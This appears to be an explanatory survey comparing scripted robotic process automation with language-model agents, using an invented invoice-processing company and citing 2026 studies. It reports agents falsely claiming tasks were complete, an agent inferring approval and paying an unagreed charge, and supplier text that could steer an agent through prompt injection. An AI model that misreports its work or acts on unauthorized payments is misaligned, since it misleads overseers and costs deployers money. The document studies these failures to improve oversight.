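# Automation agents that interact with users and learn: how they differ from scripted software robots and what oversight they need

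## Scripted software robots and automation agents: what the difference is

A scripted software robot is a program that does office work by following a fixed list of steps in other programs, usually through the same screens that employees use. This is called robotic process automation, or RPA. Companies use these robots to copy orders from one system to another, file reports and pay bills. An automation agent does the same sort of work, but an AI model chooses each step as the work proceeds. The model is usually a language model, trained on very large amounts of text and often images. An agent can therefore read a letter or write to a supplier about a missing detail, and some agents use what they learn from one case in later ones.

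Scripted robots and automation agents need different kinds of oversight. A company can read a robot's script before it runs and see every action the robot can take. This isn't possible with an agent, because the model determines some of the agent's actions only after a case arrives.

### How a scripted robot works

Most scripted robots do "swivel-chair" work, which a clerk would otherwise do by taking information from one system, such as an email inbox, applying rules to it and typing the result into another. *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), a review of the research literature, looked at 15 case studies and found that most of the automated processes were of this type. Scripted robots are attractive because nobody has to rebuild the old systems. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) calls the approach "outside-in" because the robot works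 through the user interface and leaves the underlying programs unchanged.

Developers build the list of steps in several ways. *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* (2020), a comparison of RPA tools, distinguishes tools in which they write code from tools in which they drag blocks into a flowchart. Many products can also create the script by recording every click and keystroke while an employee does the task once. Vu, Leopold and van der Aa (2025), in *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?*, reviewed the websites of 18 automation vendors and found that about 55 per cent of the vendors offered recording.

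A recorded click is only useful if the robot can find the same button tomorrow. Positions on the screen are unreliable for this, since windows move. RPA tools use selectors instead. A selector is a short description of one element on the screen and of the windows and panels that contain it. For the amount field in an accounting program it might look like this:

```
<wnd app='ledger.exe' title='Enter invoice - May 2026'/>
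<ctrl name='Total amount' role='editable text'/>
```

The top line identifies the window and the bottom line identifies the field. UiPath's *About Selectors*, a help page from one of the large RPA vendors, advises developers to pick attributes whose values stay constant, because the robot cannot find an element whose description has changed. The example breaks that advice by including the month in the window title. When the title changes on the first of June, the selector matches nothing and the robot stops. Someone has to notice the failure before a developer can repair it by having the selector accept any month.

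Between clicks, the robot follows if-then rules that compare values it has read and determine which branch of the script a case takes. A case is one item of work, such as an invoice. About 40 per cent of the vendors that Vu and colleagues examined let a company keep these rules in a decision table, where a manager can change a threshold without touching the rest of the script.

Cases usually wait in a work queue, and one or more robots take them in order of priority. Microsoft's *Work queues overview* gives the example of a supply chain process in which 20 machines work in parallel on thousands of transactions a day, all due by 11 p.m. If the automation cannot process a transaction in time, a person is notified and processes the transaction by hand.

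UiPath's *Orchestrator user guide* separates technical errors, such as a frozen program, from errors in the data, such as a phone number with a missing digit. Trying again may well fix a frozen program, but it won't supply the missing digit, so by default the software does not retry data errors, and it makes sense to tell a person. A case that the automation cannot complete and that goes to a person is called an exception, and the exception list holds the work left for staff.

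Robots can also be unattended or attended. An unattended robot runs on a schedule or when another system triggers it. An attended robot runs at an employee's request, often on the employee's own computer. *Automated Discovery of Data Transformations for Robotic Process Automation* (2020) notes that the user can give an attended robot information as it runs, and can pause or stop it at any time. Scripted robots can therefore already interact with users, but the developer decides in advance when the robot asks for something and how the question is worded.

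### The rules for 10,000 invoices

Take an invented company that receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, most of them as attachments to emails. Every night an unattended robot opens the mailbox and puts the new invoices in a queue. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into characters, extracts six fields from each: supplier number, invoice number, order number, total, currency and bank account. The robot then applies these rules in order:

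1. If the supplier number is not in the supplier list, make the invoice an exception.
2. If the ledger already holds an invoice with this number from this supplier, make it an exception.
3. If the order number is missing, or the order is closed, make it an exception.
4. If the total differs from the total of the order by more than 2 per cent, make it an exception.
5. If the bank account differs from the one in the supplier list, make it an exception.
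6. If the total is above €10,000, enter the invoice but hold the payment until a manager approves it.
7. Otherwise enter the invoice and schedule the payment for its due date.

If 15 per cent of invoices fail one of the first five rules, staff have 1,500 exceptions a month to sort out, many of which will be valid invoices. For example, a supplier who has shipped 60 of the 100 chairs on an order bills for the 60 and writes in the email that the rest will follow in May. Rule 4 rejects the invoice because its total is 40 per cent below the order. A clerk then reads the email, checks with the warehouse and books a part delivery.

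The company should add a rule for part deliveries if they are common. But then one supplier puts two orders on one invoice, and another subtracts a credit from last year. A developer has to write each rule, and for the rarest cases that takes more time than the rule will ever save. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) write in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* that scripts suit repetitive tasks in which people can foresee every situation, and that when a situation has no rule, the system either halts or needs a human.

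A gap in the rules can make the robot halt or, worse, let it carry on with an error. The list above has a gap of the second kind. The robot reads the currency, but no rule compares it with anything, so an invoice for 5,000 dollars against an order for 5,000 euros passes every check. The robot will make that mistake every time, without any sign of trouble. But a developer who reads the list can find the gap and fix it permanently by adding one line.

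### What makes an automation an agent

Agents and scripted robots differ in who chooses the next step while the work runs, what form the input may take, and whether the automation's behaviour changes after the deployer has put it to work. The deployer is the organisation that uses the automation in its own process.

The most important difference is how the steps are chosen. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by 18 researchers from universities and companies, uses this difference to distinguish automation from autonomy. It defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks exactly as specified. An autonomous agent perceives its surroundings, reasons, and chooses how to act towards a goal, within a "frame" of rules and restrictions that limit its choices.

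Their example of a university that rejects late student assignments shows how a frame differs from a script. An operational instruction would list the steps: look up the student's name and ID, record them in the database, and email the student. A normative instruction could be a single prohibition on deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent would then decide whether to send the email or make the database entry first.

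When the invoice company replaces its script with an agent, the people in charge write limits instead of steps. Rule 5 in the script is a comparison followed by a fixed consequence. For an agent, the company might write that no payment may go to a new bank account until someone has confirmed the account with the supplier by telephone, and let the agent find out whom to ask. Such a limit only helps if something enforces it when the agent does the task in an unexpected way.

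The gap between scripts and agents has narrowed in the forms of input they can handle. A script needs named fields with values of the expected kind, but about 70 per cent of the vendors in the study by Vu and colleagues offered document processing, which extracts such fields from scans. The robot still receives only the fields, so it does not receive the sentence about the remaining chairs in the same email. An agent receives the whole message and can act on that sentence, for instance by looking up what the warehouse has received.

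After deployment, a script behaves the same way until somebody edits it. Calvanese and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change in agents, adaptation and evolution. In adaptation, an agent deals with one odd case and leaves the process as it was. In evolution, the change persists and affects later cases. Evolution requires something that lasts from one case to the next, most simply a memory of notes, examples or procedures that the agent receives again in later work. Many agents have no such memory. They are still agents, since the model still chooses the steps, but they have to work out how to handle a part delivery each time one arrives.

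All three questions appear in a short piece of notation that Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, take from the theory of sequential decisions:

*aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)*  and  *mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)*

Here *aₜ* is the action at step *t*, *oₜ* is what the agent observes, and *mₜ* is its memory. The policy *π* turns observation and memory into an action, *θ* is the underlying model, and the function *μ* updates the memory afterwards. A scripted robot fits the same pattern but is much simpler. Its policy is the list that the developer wrote, its observations are a few named fields, and its memory is its place in the list, which it clears when the case ends. When *θ* is a language model, the policy is no longer a list that anyone can read through. The hole in the currency check was visible in the script, but a similar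 gap in a model's behaviour shows up only when somebody tries a case that exposes it.

Ali and colleagues evaluated ten agent platforms at a global bank. The bank's working definition of agentic AI also requires that the system invoke other systems and change their state, which excludes an assistant that only answers questions. A wrong answer from such an assistant does no harm until a person acts on it, but if an agent makes a ledger error, it is already in the accounts and the next payment run will use it.

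### The middle of the range

Ali and colleagues place automation on a continuum according to how much the system decides at run time about what to do and how to do it, and how much its designers fixed beforehand. Scripted robots are at one end, agents that plan towards open-ended goals are at the other, and most real systems fall in between.

A fixed workflow with model steps falls between scripted robots and agents. People set the order of the steps in advance, and the process calls a language model only at certain points. The invoice company could keep its seven rules unchanged, use a language model to extract the six fields, and have it read each exception and draft a note on the probable cause. The model's output may vary, but the model cannot skip the check on the bank account because it does not determine which step comes next.

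Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, gives a usable way to tell the forms apart by what determines the number of model calls. The process determines it in a fixed workflow, while the model determines it in the coding agents that software developers use, with no upper limit in the design. A workflow can also have checkpoints where someone inspects an intermediate result, whereas the user of a coding agent typically sees only the final one.

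The middle form, a workflow with model steps, seems to be the most common. Most of the company deployments that Ali and colleagues came across were of this kind, though they give no count and write from the perspective of one bank's programme. They also recommend this form, in effect, when they advise buyers to aim for the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome. That is good advice even apart from any saving in time or money, because a company does not have to supervise the choice of steps it has fixed in advance.

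A single process can also mix the forms. Dumas and colleagues distinguish between who carries out an activity and who directs the whole process, and a person, a rule-based system or an agent can fill either role. An agent may therefore carry out one step in a scripted process, or it may direct the process and call a scripted robot as a tool. A tool is any function that an agent can call to read or change something.

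Product labels are a poor guide to the difference between scripted robots and agents. Calvanese and colleagues observe that practitioners may call any software with a language model in it an agent, and researchers also use the word loosely. According to Weber, some authors apply it to every component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require the use of tools, planning, or control over the order of execution. Weber adopts the loosest of these definitions, so the step that drafts a note on an exception counts as an agent. Calvanese and colleagues also include a category of software agents that run program code "without deliberation", which would seem to cover ordinary scripted robots.

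Product labels carry some information. Across 22 systems, Weber found that vendors use "copilot" fairly consistently for assistants that perform one step at a time while a user watches and can confirm or correct it. The vendors' later shift to "agent" coincided with products that plan several steps and show the user the outcome. But Weber classified the systems alone, largely from vendors' own documentation. RPA vendors also now sell platforms on which a customer can build a script, a workflow with model steps, or an agent, so you can't tell from the platform's name which one the customer built.

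To distinguish an agent from a fixed workflow, a buyer can ask whether the model can add, skip or reorder steps, and whether it decides when the case is finished. The buyer can test this with an invoice that the flowchart has no branch for. A fixed workflow will stop or send the invoice down an unsuitable branch, while an agent will try to handle it some other way.

### From the mail clerk of 1993 to ProAgent

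Software that learns an office worker's habits is older than the RPA industry. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described two prototypes from the MIT Media Lab, a "mail clerk" that handled email and a calendar manager that scheduled meetings. Existing assistants relied either on rules that users had to write and maintain or on a large, fixed body of knowledge that engineers entered by hand. Maes and Kozierok wanted the program to learn its behaviour by observing the user.

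Whenever the user did something, the mail clerk program stored the action along with the situation (sender, subject keywords, whether the user had read the message). When a new message arrived, the program found the most similar stored situations, for example the closest five, and predicted the action that fitted them best. It also computed a confidence level, which was higher when the nearest examples involved the same action and closely resembled the new case. If the confidence exceeded a "tell-me" threshold, the program suggested the action. If it exceeded a higher "do-it" threshold, the program acted without asking and kept a report for the user to inspect. Users set both thresholds separately for each action, so they could require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse.

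Maes brought the idea to a wider readership in 1994 with the article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. Brandeis University's lecture notes *Agents* summarise the article, which addressed two problems, competence (how the agent gets the knowledge it needs to help) and trust (how the user becomes comfortable delegating to it).

The mail clerk is a mixed case on the three questions. Its behaviour changed more after deployment than that of many present-day agents. But its input was limited to features that its programmers had coded by hand, and it predicted single actions, whereas an agent would work out a sequence. A system can learn without being free to choose its steps, and vice versa.

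In the 2010s vendors began to combine RPA with machine learning and sold the result as "intelligent" or "cognitive" automation. The learning was mostly confined to supporting programs that read documents or sorted messages. *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* lists "self-learning" as a feature of RPA tools, meaning the ability to work out which recorded clicks belong to the same routine and which routines are worth automating. The tools do both before the robot starts work, and the resulting script is as fixed as any other.

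Language models made it practical to make the choice while the process runs. *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023) proposed the name "agentic process automation". In its design, a language model first writes the workflow as program code from a plain-language request, then takes over at the points where rules are not enough. Two components handle these points. ControlAgent picks which branch to follow, and DataAgent handles tasks such as writing a report.

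Their demonstration used OpenAI's GPT-4 and the workflow platform n8n to process a manager's spreadsheet of business lines. If a line serves consumers, its profit should be sent in a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. If it serves other businesses, the responsible manager should get an email with an analysis. ProAgent built a workflow of seven nodes, and in the two runs that Ye and colleagues present, ControlAgent correctly sorted an online marketplace and a business software line. The email about the software line described customer feedback as "overwhelmingly positive". The published description of the line contains nothing about feedback, although the spreadsheet may have held more.

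One worked case shows that the design can work, but not how often it would fail over 10,000 invoices. ProAgent was also not quite an agent in the full sense. The finished workflow runs in a fixed order and uses a model at two points, which puts it in the middle of the continuum, even though DataAgent runs a small loop inside its node. The larger novelty was that a model wrote the fixed part of the workflow.

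### The three forms compared

| | Scripted robot | Fixed workflow with model steps | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Named fields in an expected format; OCR can extract them from scans | Free text and images at the model steps, named fields elsewhere | Free text, images, messages from people and results from tools, at any step |
| Choice of steps | The developer, before the work starts | The developer sets the order; a model fills in single steps or picks among listed branches | The model, during the run, within whatever limits the deployer enforces |
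| Change over time | None until somebody edits the script | The order stays fixed; the output of model steps can shift if someone changes the model or its instructions | Possible from case to case if the agent has a memory |
| Typical failure | Stops when a screen or a data format changes, or repeats the same mistake wherever a rule is missing | A model step misreads a total, and the later steps process the wrong figure correctly | Finishes the case by a route nobody intended, such as paying a new bank account on the strength of an email |

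## How an agent reads a case and chooses the next step

An agent handles a case in a loop. A program sends the language model a description of the case and everything that has happened so far. The model returns one action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the next description. The loop repeats until the model marks the case as finished or the program reaches a step limit, and this whole attempt at the case is called a run.

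### What goes into the model and what comes out

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, and the program around it carries out actions such as opening a ledger or pressing a button. For each step, the program gives the model its instructions (the goal, the company's rules and a description of each tool), the documents in the case, the current view of the software and a record of the earlier steps. If the agent works through the screen, the view is a screenshot or a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the page.

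The model typically writes out some reasoning and then an action in a format that the program can recognise. An agent that needs the purchase order behind an invoice might produce this:

```
{"tool": "get_purchase_order", "arguments": {"order_number": "4471"}}
```

The program looks up order 4471 and adds the order's contents to the model's next input. An agent that works through the screen would instead click at a pair of coordinates, and the model's next input would contain a new screenshot.

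Within a run, the model has only the information the program sends it, so errors in that input carry through to its work. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) attributes failures of business agents to outdated procedures, gaps in the knowledge base and faulty tool descriptions. If the instructions still give last year's price tolerance, the agent will apply it, and its reasoning will look sound.

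### A decision process with incomplete observation

The standard mathematical description of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of that state. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that work through graphical user interfaces (GUIs), write it as

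*M = (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, H)*

For the invoice company the symbols have these meanings:

- *S* is the set of possible states. A state is everything that is true of the company's systems at one moment, including records that no screen is showing.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the agent, such as clicks, keystrokes and tool calls.
- *O* is the set of possible observations, such as screenshots and replies from tools.
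- *T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)* is the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. It is a probability because the same click may work today and fail tomorrow on a slow network.
- *Z(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ₋₁)* is the probability of each observation, given the true state and the previous action.
- *R(sₜ, aₜ)* is the reward, a number that scores an action in a state. Often it is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every other step.
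- *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- *H* is the horizon, the largest number of steps allowed.

The agent doesn't know the state *sₜ*, so it has to choose on the basis of the history *hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)*, which is everything it has seen and done in the run. Its policy *π(aₜ | hₜ)* gives the probability of each action after that history. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

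*J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]*, summed from *t* = 0 to *H*

Learning which step to choose is hard when the reward arrives only at the end of a task. Hu and colleagues put the typical length of a screen task at 50 to 200 steps, and a final score of 0 doesn't show which of them was wrong. A model can instead be trained to copy recorded human work, but one wrong click can then lead to screens that the recordings never contained. If the model errs at a rate of *ε* per step, its total error over a task of *H* steps can therefore grow in proportion to *H²ε* in the worst case, where doubling the length of the task would quadruple the total error.

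For an office agent, the most troublesome part of the model is the gap between the system's state (*S*) and what the agent observes (*O*). In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment and support requests. The environment contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two devices to an employee with sufficient security clearance. A hidden workflow lowers the clearance of anyone who has more than three devices, and another then removes every device that requires the old level, but the agent receives only success messages.

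Gupta and colleagues ran the same tasks first with ordinary tool replies alone, then with an added audit log that listed each changed field's old and new values. The log raised the success rate as much as sevenfold. Many failures therefore came from missing information, which a better model would not necessarily supply. But audit logs are slow and expensive in many real systems and often require high access rights. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), which uses the same environment, lists delayed side effects among the hidden consequences, and these may occur after the agent has closed the case.

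### Screen, prepared tools or command line

The way a company connects an agent to its software also affects what the agent can see and do. A screen agent clicks and types as an employee would. An agent with prepared tools picks from functions that a developer has written, such as "create invoice". It often reaches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. A command-line agent writes commands and short programs that send requests to the software's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the software.

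*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab (a platform for software developers) and ERPNext (a system for accounts, orders and stock). After most runs, a program checked the platform's records to see whether the agent had produced the requested result. The table gives the success rate and the average model cost per task.

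| Model | Prepared tools | Screen | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

With three of the four models, screen and command line scored within about a point of each other. Using the screen cost two to eight times as much because each step sends the model a long page description or a screenshot. It was also slower. With Sonnet 4.6, tasks averaged 123 seconds through the screen and 53 through the command line. Newer models have since come out, so the gaps between the columns are probably more informative than the percentages.

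The low figures for prepared tools mostly reflect the particular tools tested rather than the whole approach. Bechard and colleagues used publicly available tool sets unchanged. The ServiceNow set had 83 tools, but none of them offered a way to do 210 of the 330 tasks. The ERPNext set had only seven, but these could create, read or update any kind of record, and agents completed between 56 and 69 per cent of the tasks there. When Bechard and colleagues counted only the types of task that all three kinds of agent could attempt, agents using prepared tools completed 52 to 60 per cent overall. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the tools lacked a field the task needed.

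With no command line but one general tool that could send any request to the API, the agent completed 73.5 per cent of all tasks with Sonnet 4.6, at $0.15 each, and 79.2 per cent with Opus 4.6, at $0.25. The advantage of the command line was therefore mostly its unrestricted access to the API. This is awkward for a company that wants to limit what the agent can do, for example by giving it a tool that can read orders but not make payments. But the invoice company knows which fields its process needs and can write narrow tools that include them, so it need not accept the success rates of off-the-shelf tools.

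Hu and colleagues point to old systems in finance and healthcare that have no API, where an agent has to use the screen just as a scripted robot does. Where an agent can use both the screen and the command line, having both can help if the model is good at choosing between them. On ServiceNow, an agent running Sonnet 4.6 would have scored 89.1 per cent if it had made the best choice for every task. When given both, it scored only 72.1 per cent, while an agent running Opus scored 83.0 per cent.

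Bechard and colleagues all work for ServiceNow. They describe their tasks as simple, mostly a handful of API calls in one system, whereas an invoice usually involves several systems. An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent handles every case of the same kind, which a later section covers.

### An invoice that is 4 per cent too high

Suppose the invoice company ordered 200 chairs at €40 each, a total of €8,000. The supplier's invoice is for €8,320. In the accompanying email, the supplier writes that fuel has become more expensive and that it has added €320 for delivery, "as agreed with your purchasing department".

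The scripted robot stops at its rule on totals because the difference of 320 is 4 per cent of 8,000, and the tolerance is 2 per cent. It flags the invoice as an exception before checking the bank account. Ordinary accounting software works the same way. According to Sage Intacct's *Match tolerances overview*, an invoice outside the tolerance goes to a purchasing manager, who corrects it or overrides the exception.

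A better script could narrow the problem down. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation* describes a "three-way match", which compares the invoice's unit price with the order and its quantity with the warehouse receipt, and a separate check on charges such as freight. A robot following these rules could report that only the delivery charge is wrong.

An agent might proceed like this:

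1. It reads the invoice and the email, sees a separate line of €320 for delivery, and requests the order.
2. The order shows 200 chairs at €40 and no delivery charge. The agent requests the warehouse receipt.
3. The receipt shows that 200 chairs arrived, so price and quantity are correct and delivery accounts for the whole difference. The agent compares the bank account with the supplier list.
4. The account matches. The agent searches the order notes and the purchasing department's messages for the agreement that the email mentions.
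5. If it finds a message in which the buyer accepts the charge, it attaches the message and recommends that the purchasing manager approve the exception. If it finds nothing, it asks the buyer.

At step 4 the agent could make a mistake that is easy to miss. It could reason that the supplier has explained the difference, the amount matches to the cent, the chairs have arrived and the account is correct, so purchasing must have approved the charge, and then schedule €8,320 for payment. Everything it checked is true, but none of it shows whether anyone agreed to pay for delivery. The only evidence of that is a sentence from the supplier, who will receive the money. Someone could also write such a sentence to steer the agent, which is a form of prompt injection covered in a later section.

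Making an undeserved payment is a worse error than asking the buyer an unnecessary question, because the question takes a few minutes and the money may never be recovered. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build working agents, includes a task in which the agent must flag invoices that a human should stop, and it treats a missed flag as the more serious error. Correct decisions over all 60 invoices make up 30 per cent of the score, and the share of faulty invoices that the agent flagged makes up another 30 per cent. An agent that flags everything would earn the second part in full but lose much of the first. The rest of the score depends on whether the agent names the right kind of discrepancy and gives a reason specific enough for a reviewer to act on.

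### Misread fields and pages that have not loaded

The agent can also reason correctly from a wrong observation. If it misreads the total as €8,120, the difference shrinks to 1.5 per cent and the invoice passes. Field names can also mislead it. Bechard and colleagues describe a setting in ERPNext called *so_required*, where the value 1 allows invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests. Agents had particular difficulty reading figures in charts. Averaged over the four models, screen agents completed 36 per cent of tasks that involved reading ServiceNow dashboards, and command-line agents completed 39 per cent.

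A screenshot shows one moment, and the page may still be loading. If an agent searches for earlier invoices and takes the screenshot too soon, it sees the same empty table it would see if the search had found no duplicates.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, measured how much such disturbances affect agents. They built 207 tasks, 172 on websites and 35 on phones, and added 42 types of everyday interface noise, such as pop-ups, delays, interruptions and confusing labels. Seven agents tried clean and noisy versions of the tasks that suited them. Each agent had three attempts per version, with at most ten steps per attempt, and a task counted as complete if at least one attempt succeeded.

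Every agent did worse with noise. The strongest web agent fell from 85.6 to 71.4 per cent of tasks and the weakest from 31.3 to 17.9. The two phone agents both completed 40.0 per cent of the clean tasks, but one fell to 25.7 per cent and the other to 8.6, so a good result on clean pages is a poor guide to performance on messy ones. The average loss, as a share of the clean result, depended on the type of noise:

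| Type of noise | What it changes | Relative loss in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When information appears, through delays or interruptions | 35.3% |
| Logical | What labels and messages seem to mean | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | How the interface responds to an action | 23.1% |
| Visual | How elements look and where they are | 16.0% |

Agents tolerate a new screen layout fairly well but have trouble with timing. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect from scripted robots, which can wait until a named element appears but commonly have trouble when a screen changes.

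Noise also led to more unsafe actions. For each task, Wu and colleagues listed actions and consequences that an agent should avoid. Claude Computer Use, Anthropic's screen agent, avoided them in 98.6 per cent of clean runs and 78.6 per cent of noisy ones. An AI model, GPT-5.5, scored the runs, though it agreed with human judges on safety in 97 per cent of a sample. The completion figures overstate likely success in payment work, since a company usually wants the first attempt to succeed and a failed attempt may leave entries behind. The ten-step limit, however, lowers the figures, because an agent that recovers slowly may run out of steps.

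### Assuming that an action worked

A success message may mean only that the system received the request. In one type of ServiceNow task, an administrator's agent has to impersonate another user, a normal function for support staff. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, command-line agents found what appeared to be the right address and received the standard web code for success, but nothing happened because the function depends on data stored in the browser. These agents failed all ten such tasks with every model, while screen agents, which could see whose account was open, completed 95 per cent.

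In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called VeriGUI to check each action before taking the next. At every step, it produces its reasoning, a judgment on whether the previous action worked, the next action, and a prediction of what the screen should show afterwards. It then checks the screen against that prediction at the following step. If the agent clicks "Post invoice" and predicts a confirmation page, but the form is unchanged, it concludes that the click failed.

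Recordings of successful work contain few failures to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues made some. They took a screen from before an action and paired it with a history claiming that the action had already taken place. The correct response was to report "no change" and try something else. These examples made up 30 per cent of the first stage of training. In the second stage, the model generated several answers to each example and learned from a score:

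*R = R_act + 0.5 R_eff + 0.5 R_ver*

*R_act* is 1 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one. *R_eff* measures how closely the predicted effect matches a reference description, and it is 0 if the action is wrong. *R_ver* scores the judgment on the previous action. It is 1 for a correct judgment, −0.5 for reporting failure after a success, and −2 for reporting success after a failure. The last penalty is larger because an unnoticed failure can spoil all the steps that follow.

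Zhang and colleagues built the agent in two sizes, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and tested it on staged failures. The smaller version chose a correct recovery action in 51.1 per cent of cases, compared with 35.0 per cent for the model it started from. Training only on successful examples had lowered the rate to 29.7 per cent, so an agent trained this way may become worse at noticing failures. The larger version chose correctly in 52.5 per cent of cases. It repeated the failed action in 15.6 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for its starting model.

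The improvement also appeared in live software, where Zhang and colleagues did not stage the failures. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in real phone apps, the larger version completed 25.1 per cent of the tasks, while its starting model completed 14.9 per cent. The checks lengthened runs by about 29 per cent, from 11.3 seconds to 14.6.

These models are small, and their absolute rates are far too low for office work. VeriGUI's training also covers just one kind of failure, an action that leaves the screen unchanged. If the agent posts the invoice to the wrong supplier, the screen changes and a confirmation appears, so the agent would notice the mistake only if its prediction had included the supplier's name.

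### Repeating steps and stopping too early

An agent that misses a failure may try the same action again and again. Zhang and colleagues cite tests of phone agents, covering 1,265 task executions, in which 72.3 per cent of failures were timeouts after repeated actions that had no effect. Repetition seems to be less common with stronger models. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 361 desktop tasks and found loops in 20.7 per cent of the failed tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly light model, and in 12.1 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

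Their remedy for loops works in stages. If the agent tries the same action twice with no visible change, it must switch to another method, for example from the mouse to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen comes up three times, the agent must change its whole approach. A separate model call also reviews the recent steps and can forbid a repeated action. With Gemini 3 Flash, these measures cut the share of steps wasted in loops from 4.9 to 2.8 per cent.

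An agent stuck in a loop eventually reaches its step limit, so someone can see that the case is unfinished. Stopping too early is harder to notice because the agent reports success. Without a special check, Sonnet 4.6 falsely reported that the work was complete in 105 of 361 tasks, which was 95.5 per cent of the tasks it failed.

Han and colleagues added a list of conditions that must be visible on the screen before the agent may stop, and a second model call that reviews each claim of completion. In one task, the agent had to turn a slide number red. The second call rejected its first claim because the number was still grey, and its second because the agent had not saved the file. Overall, the check only reduced false claims from 105 to 91. It also uses up steps. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 50 steps, the agent completed 63.1 per cent of tasks with the check and 66.0 per cent without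 it. With a limit of 100 steps, the check helped slightly.

The invoice company can check the ledger for the invoice instead of relying on a screenshot or the agent's own report. But a check that looks only for the expected entry can miss a second one. Bechard and colleagues found a run in which the agent created two problem reports when the task asked for one, and their test counted it as a success because a matching report existed. With invoices, the same mistake could lead the company to pay the supplier twice, so the check also has to count the entries.

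## How an agent asks, explains and reports to people

An agent exchanges messages with people as it works. For the invoice that was 4 per cent too high, it might ask the buyer about the delivery charge, tell the supplier that the payment is on hold, and answer a manager who wants to know why. A scripted robot can use a person's reply only if it is in a form the script expects, whereas an agent receives the whole reply as input for its next step, so anything a person writes may change what it does.

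### How a remark becomes an action

Calvanese and colleagues use the term "conversational actionability" for an agent's ability to connect conversation with action, and they list four functions that it can cover. In the invoice company they might look like this:

| Function | What the agent does | Possible message | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Gives information about the process or a case | "Did we pay invoice 88213?" | Someone believes a wrong answer |
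| Recommend | Suggests how to handle a case or improve later ones | "What should I do about this delivery charge?" | Someone may follow bad advice |
| Create | Drafts a description of a process from data and people's knowledge | "Write down how we handle part deliveries." | Later cases may follow a faulty procedure |
| Execute | Moves a case to a new state | "Release the payment." | Money leaves the account |

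People don't keep these functions apart when they write. Suppose the agent asks about the €320 for delivery and the buyer replies, "That seems fair, they're a reliable supplier." The program adds the reply to the model's next input, and the model may return:

```
{"tool": "release_payment", "arguments": {"invoice": "88213"}}
```

The buyer may have meant only that the price was reasonable, without remembering whether anyone had agreed to it. The second half of the remark is even less clear, and an agent with a memory could store it as a reason to check this supplier less carefully in future. Calvanese and colleagues write that a conversation can trigger changes to priorities and to the process itself, so a remark about one invoice may affect hundreds of others.

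The company can limit this by giving the agent different tools depending on who is writing. When a supplier writes, for example, the agent might be able to look up only that supplier's invoices. Before making a payment, the agent can restate the action in full ("Release €8,320 for invoice 88213, including €320 for delivery that is not on the order?") and wait for a yes from someone authorized to give it.

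Even when an agent only answers a question, it can make a guess sound like a fact. If a supplier asks when its money will arrive, the date might come from the payment schedule, a statistical forecast or a simulation. Calvanese and colleagues point out that these sources deserve different levels of trust. If the agent just replies "You will have it on Friday", the supplier can't tell which source the date came from.

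### When to ask and when to act

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, gives a general method for deciding when a program should ask before acting. "Mixed initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step. The paper describes LookOut, a program that helped users of Microsoft's email software schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

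Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal *G*, given the evidence in the email. Each combination of choice and goal has a utility *u*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the result is for the user. Writing *A* for acting, *D* for asking (dialogue) and *N* for doing nothing, the expected utilities are:

*EU(A) = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)*

*EU(D) = p × u(D, G) + (1 − p) × u(D, not G)*

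*EU(N) = p × u(N, G) + (1 − p) × u(N, not G)*

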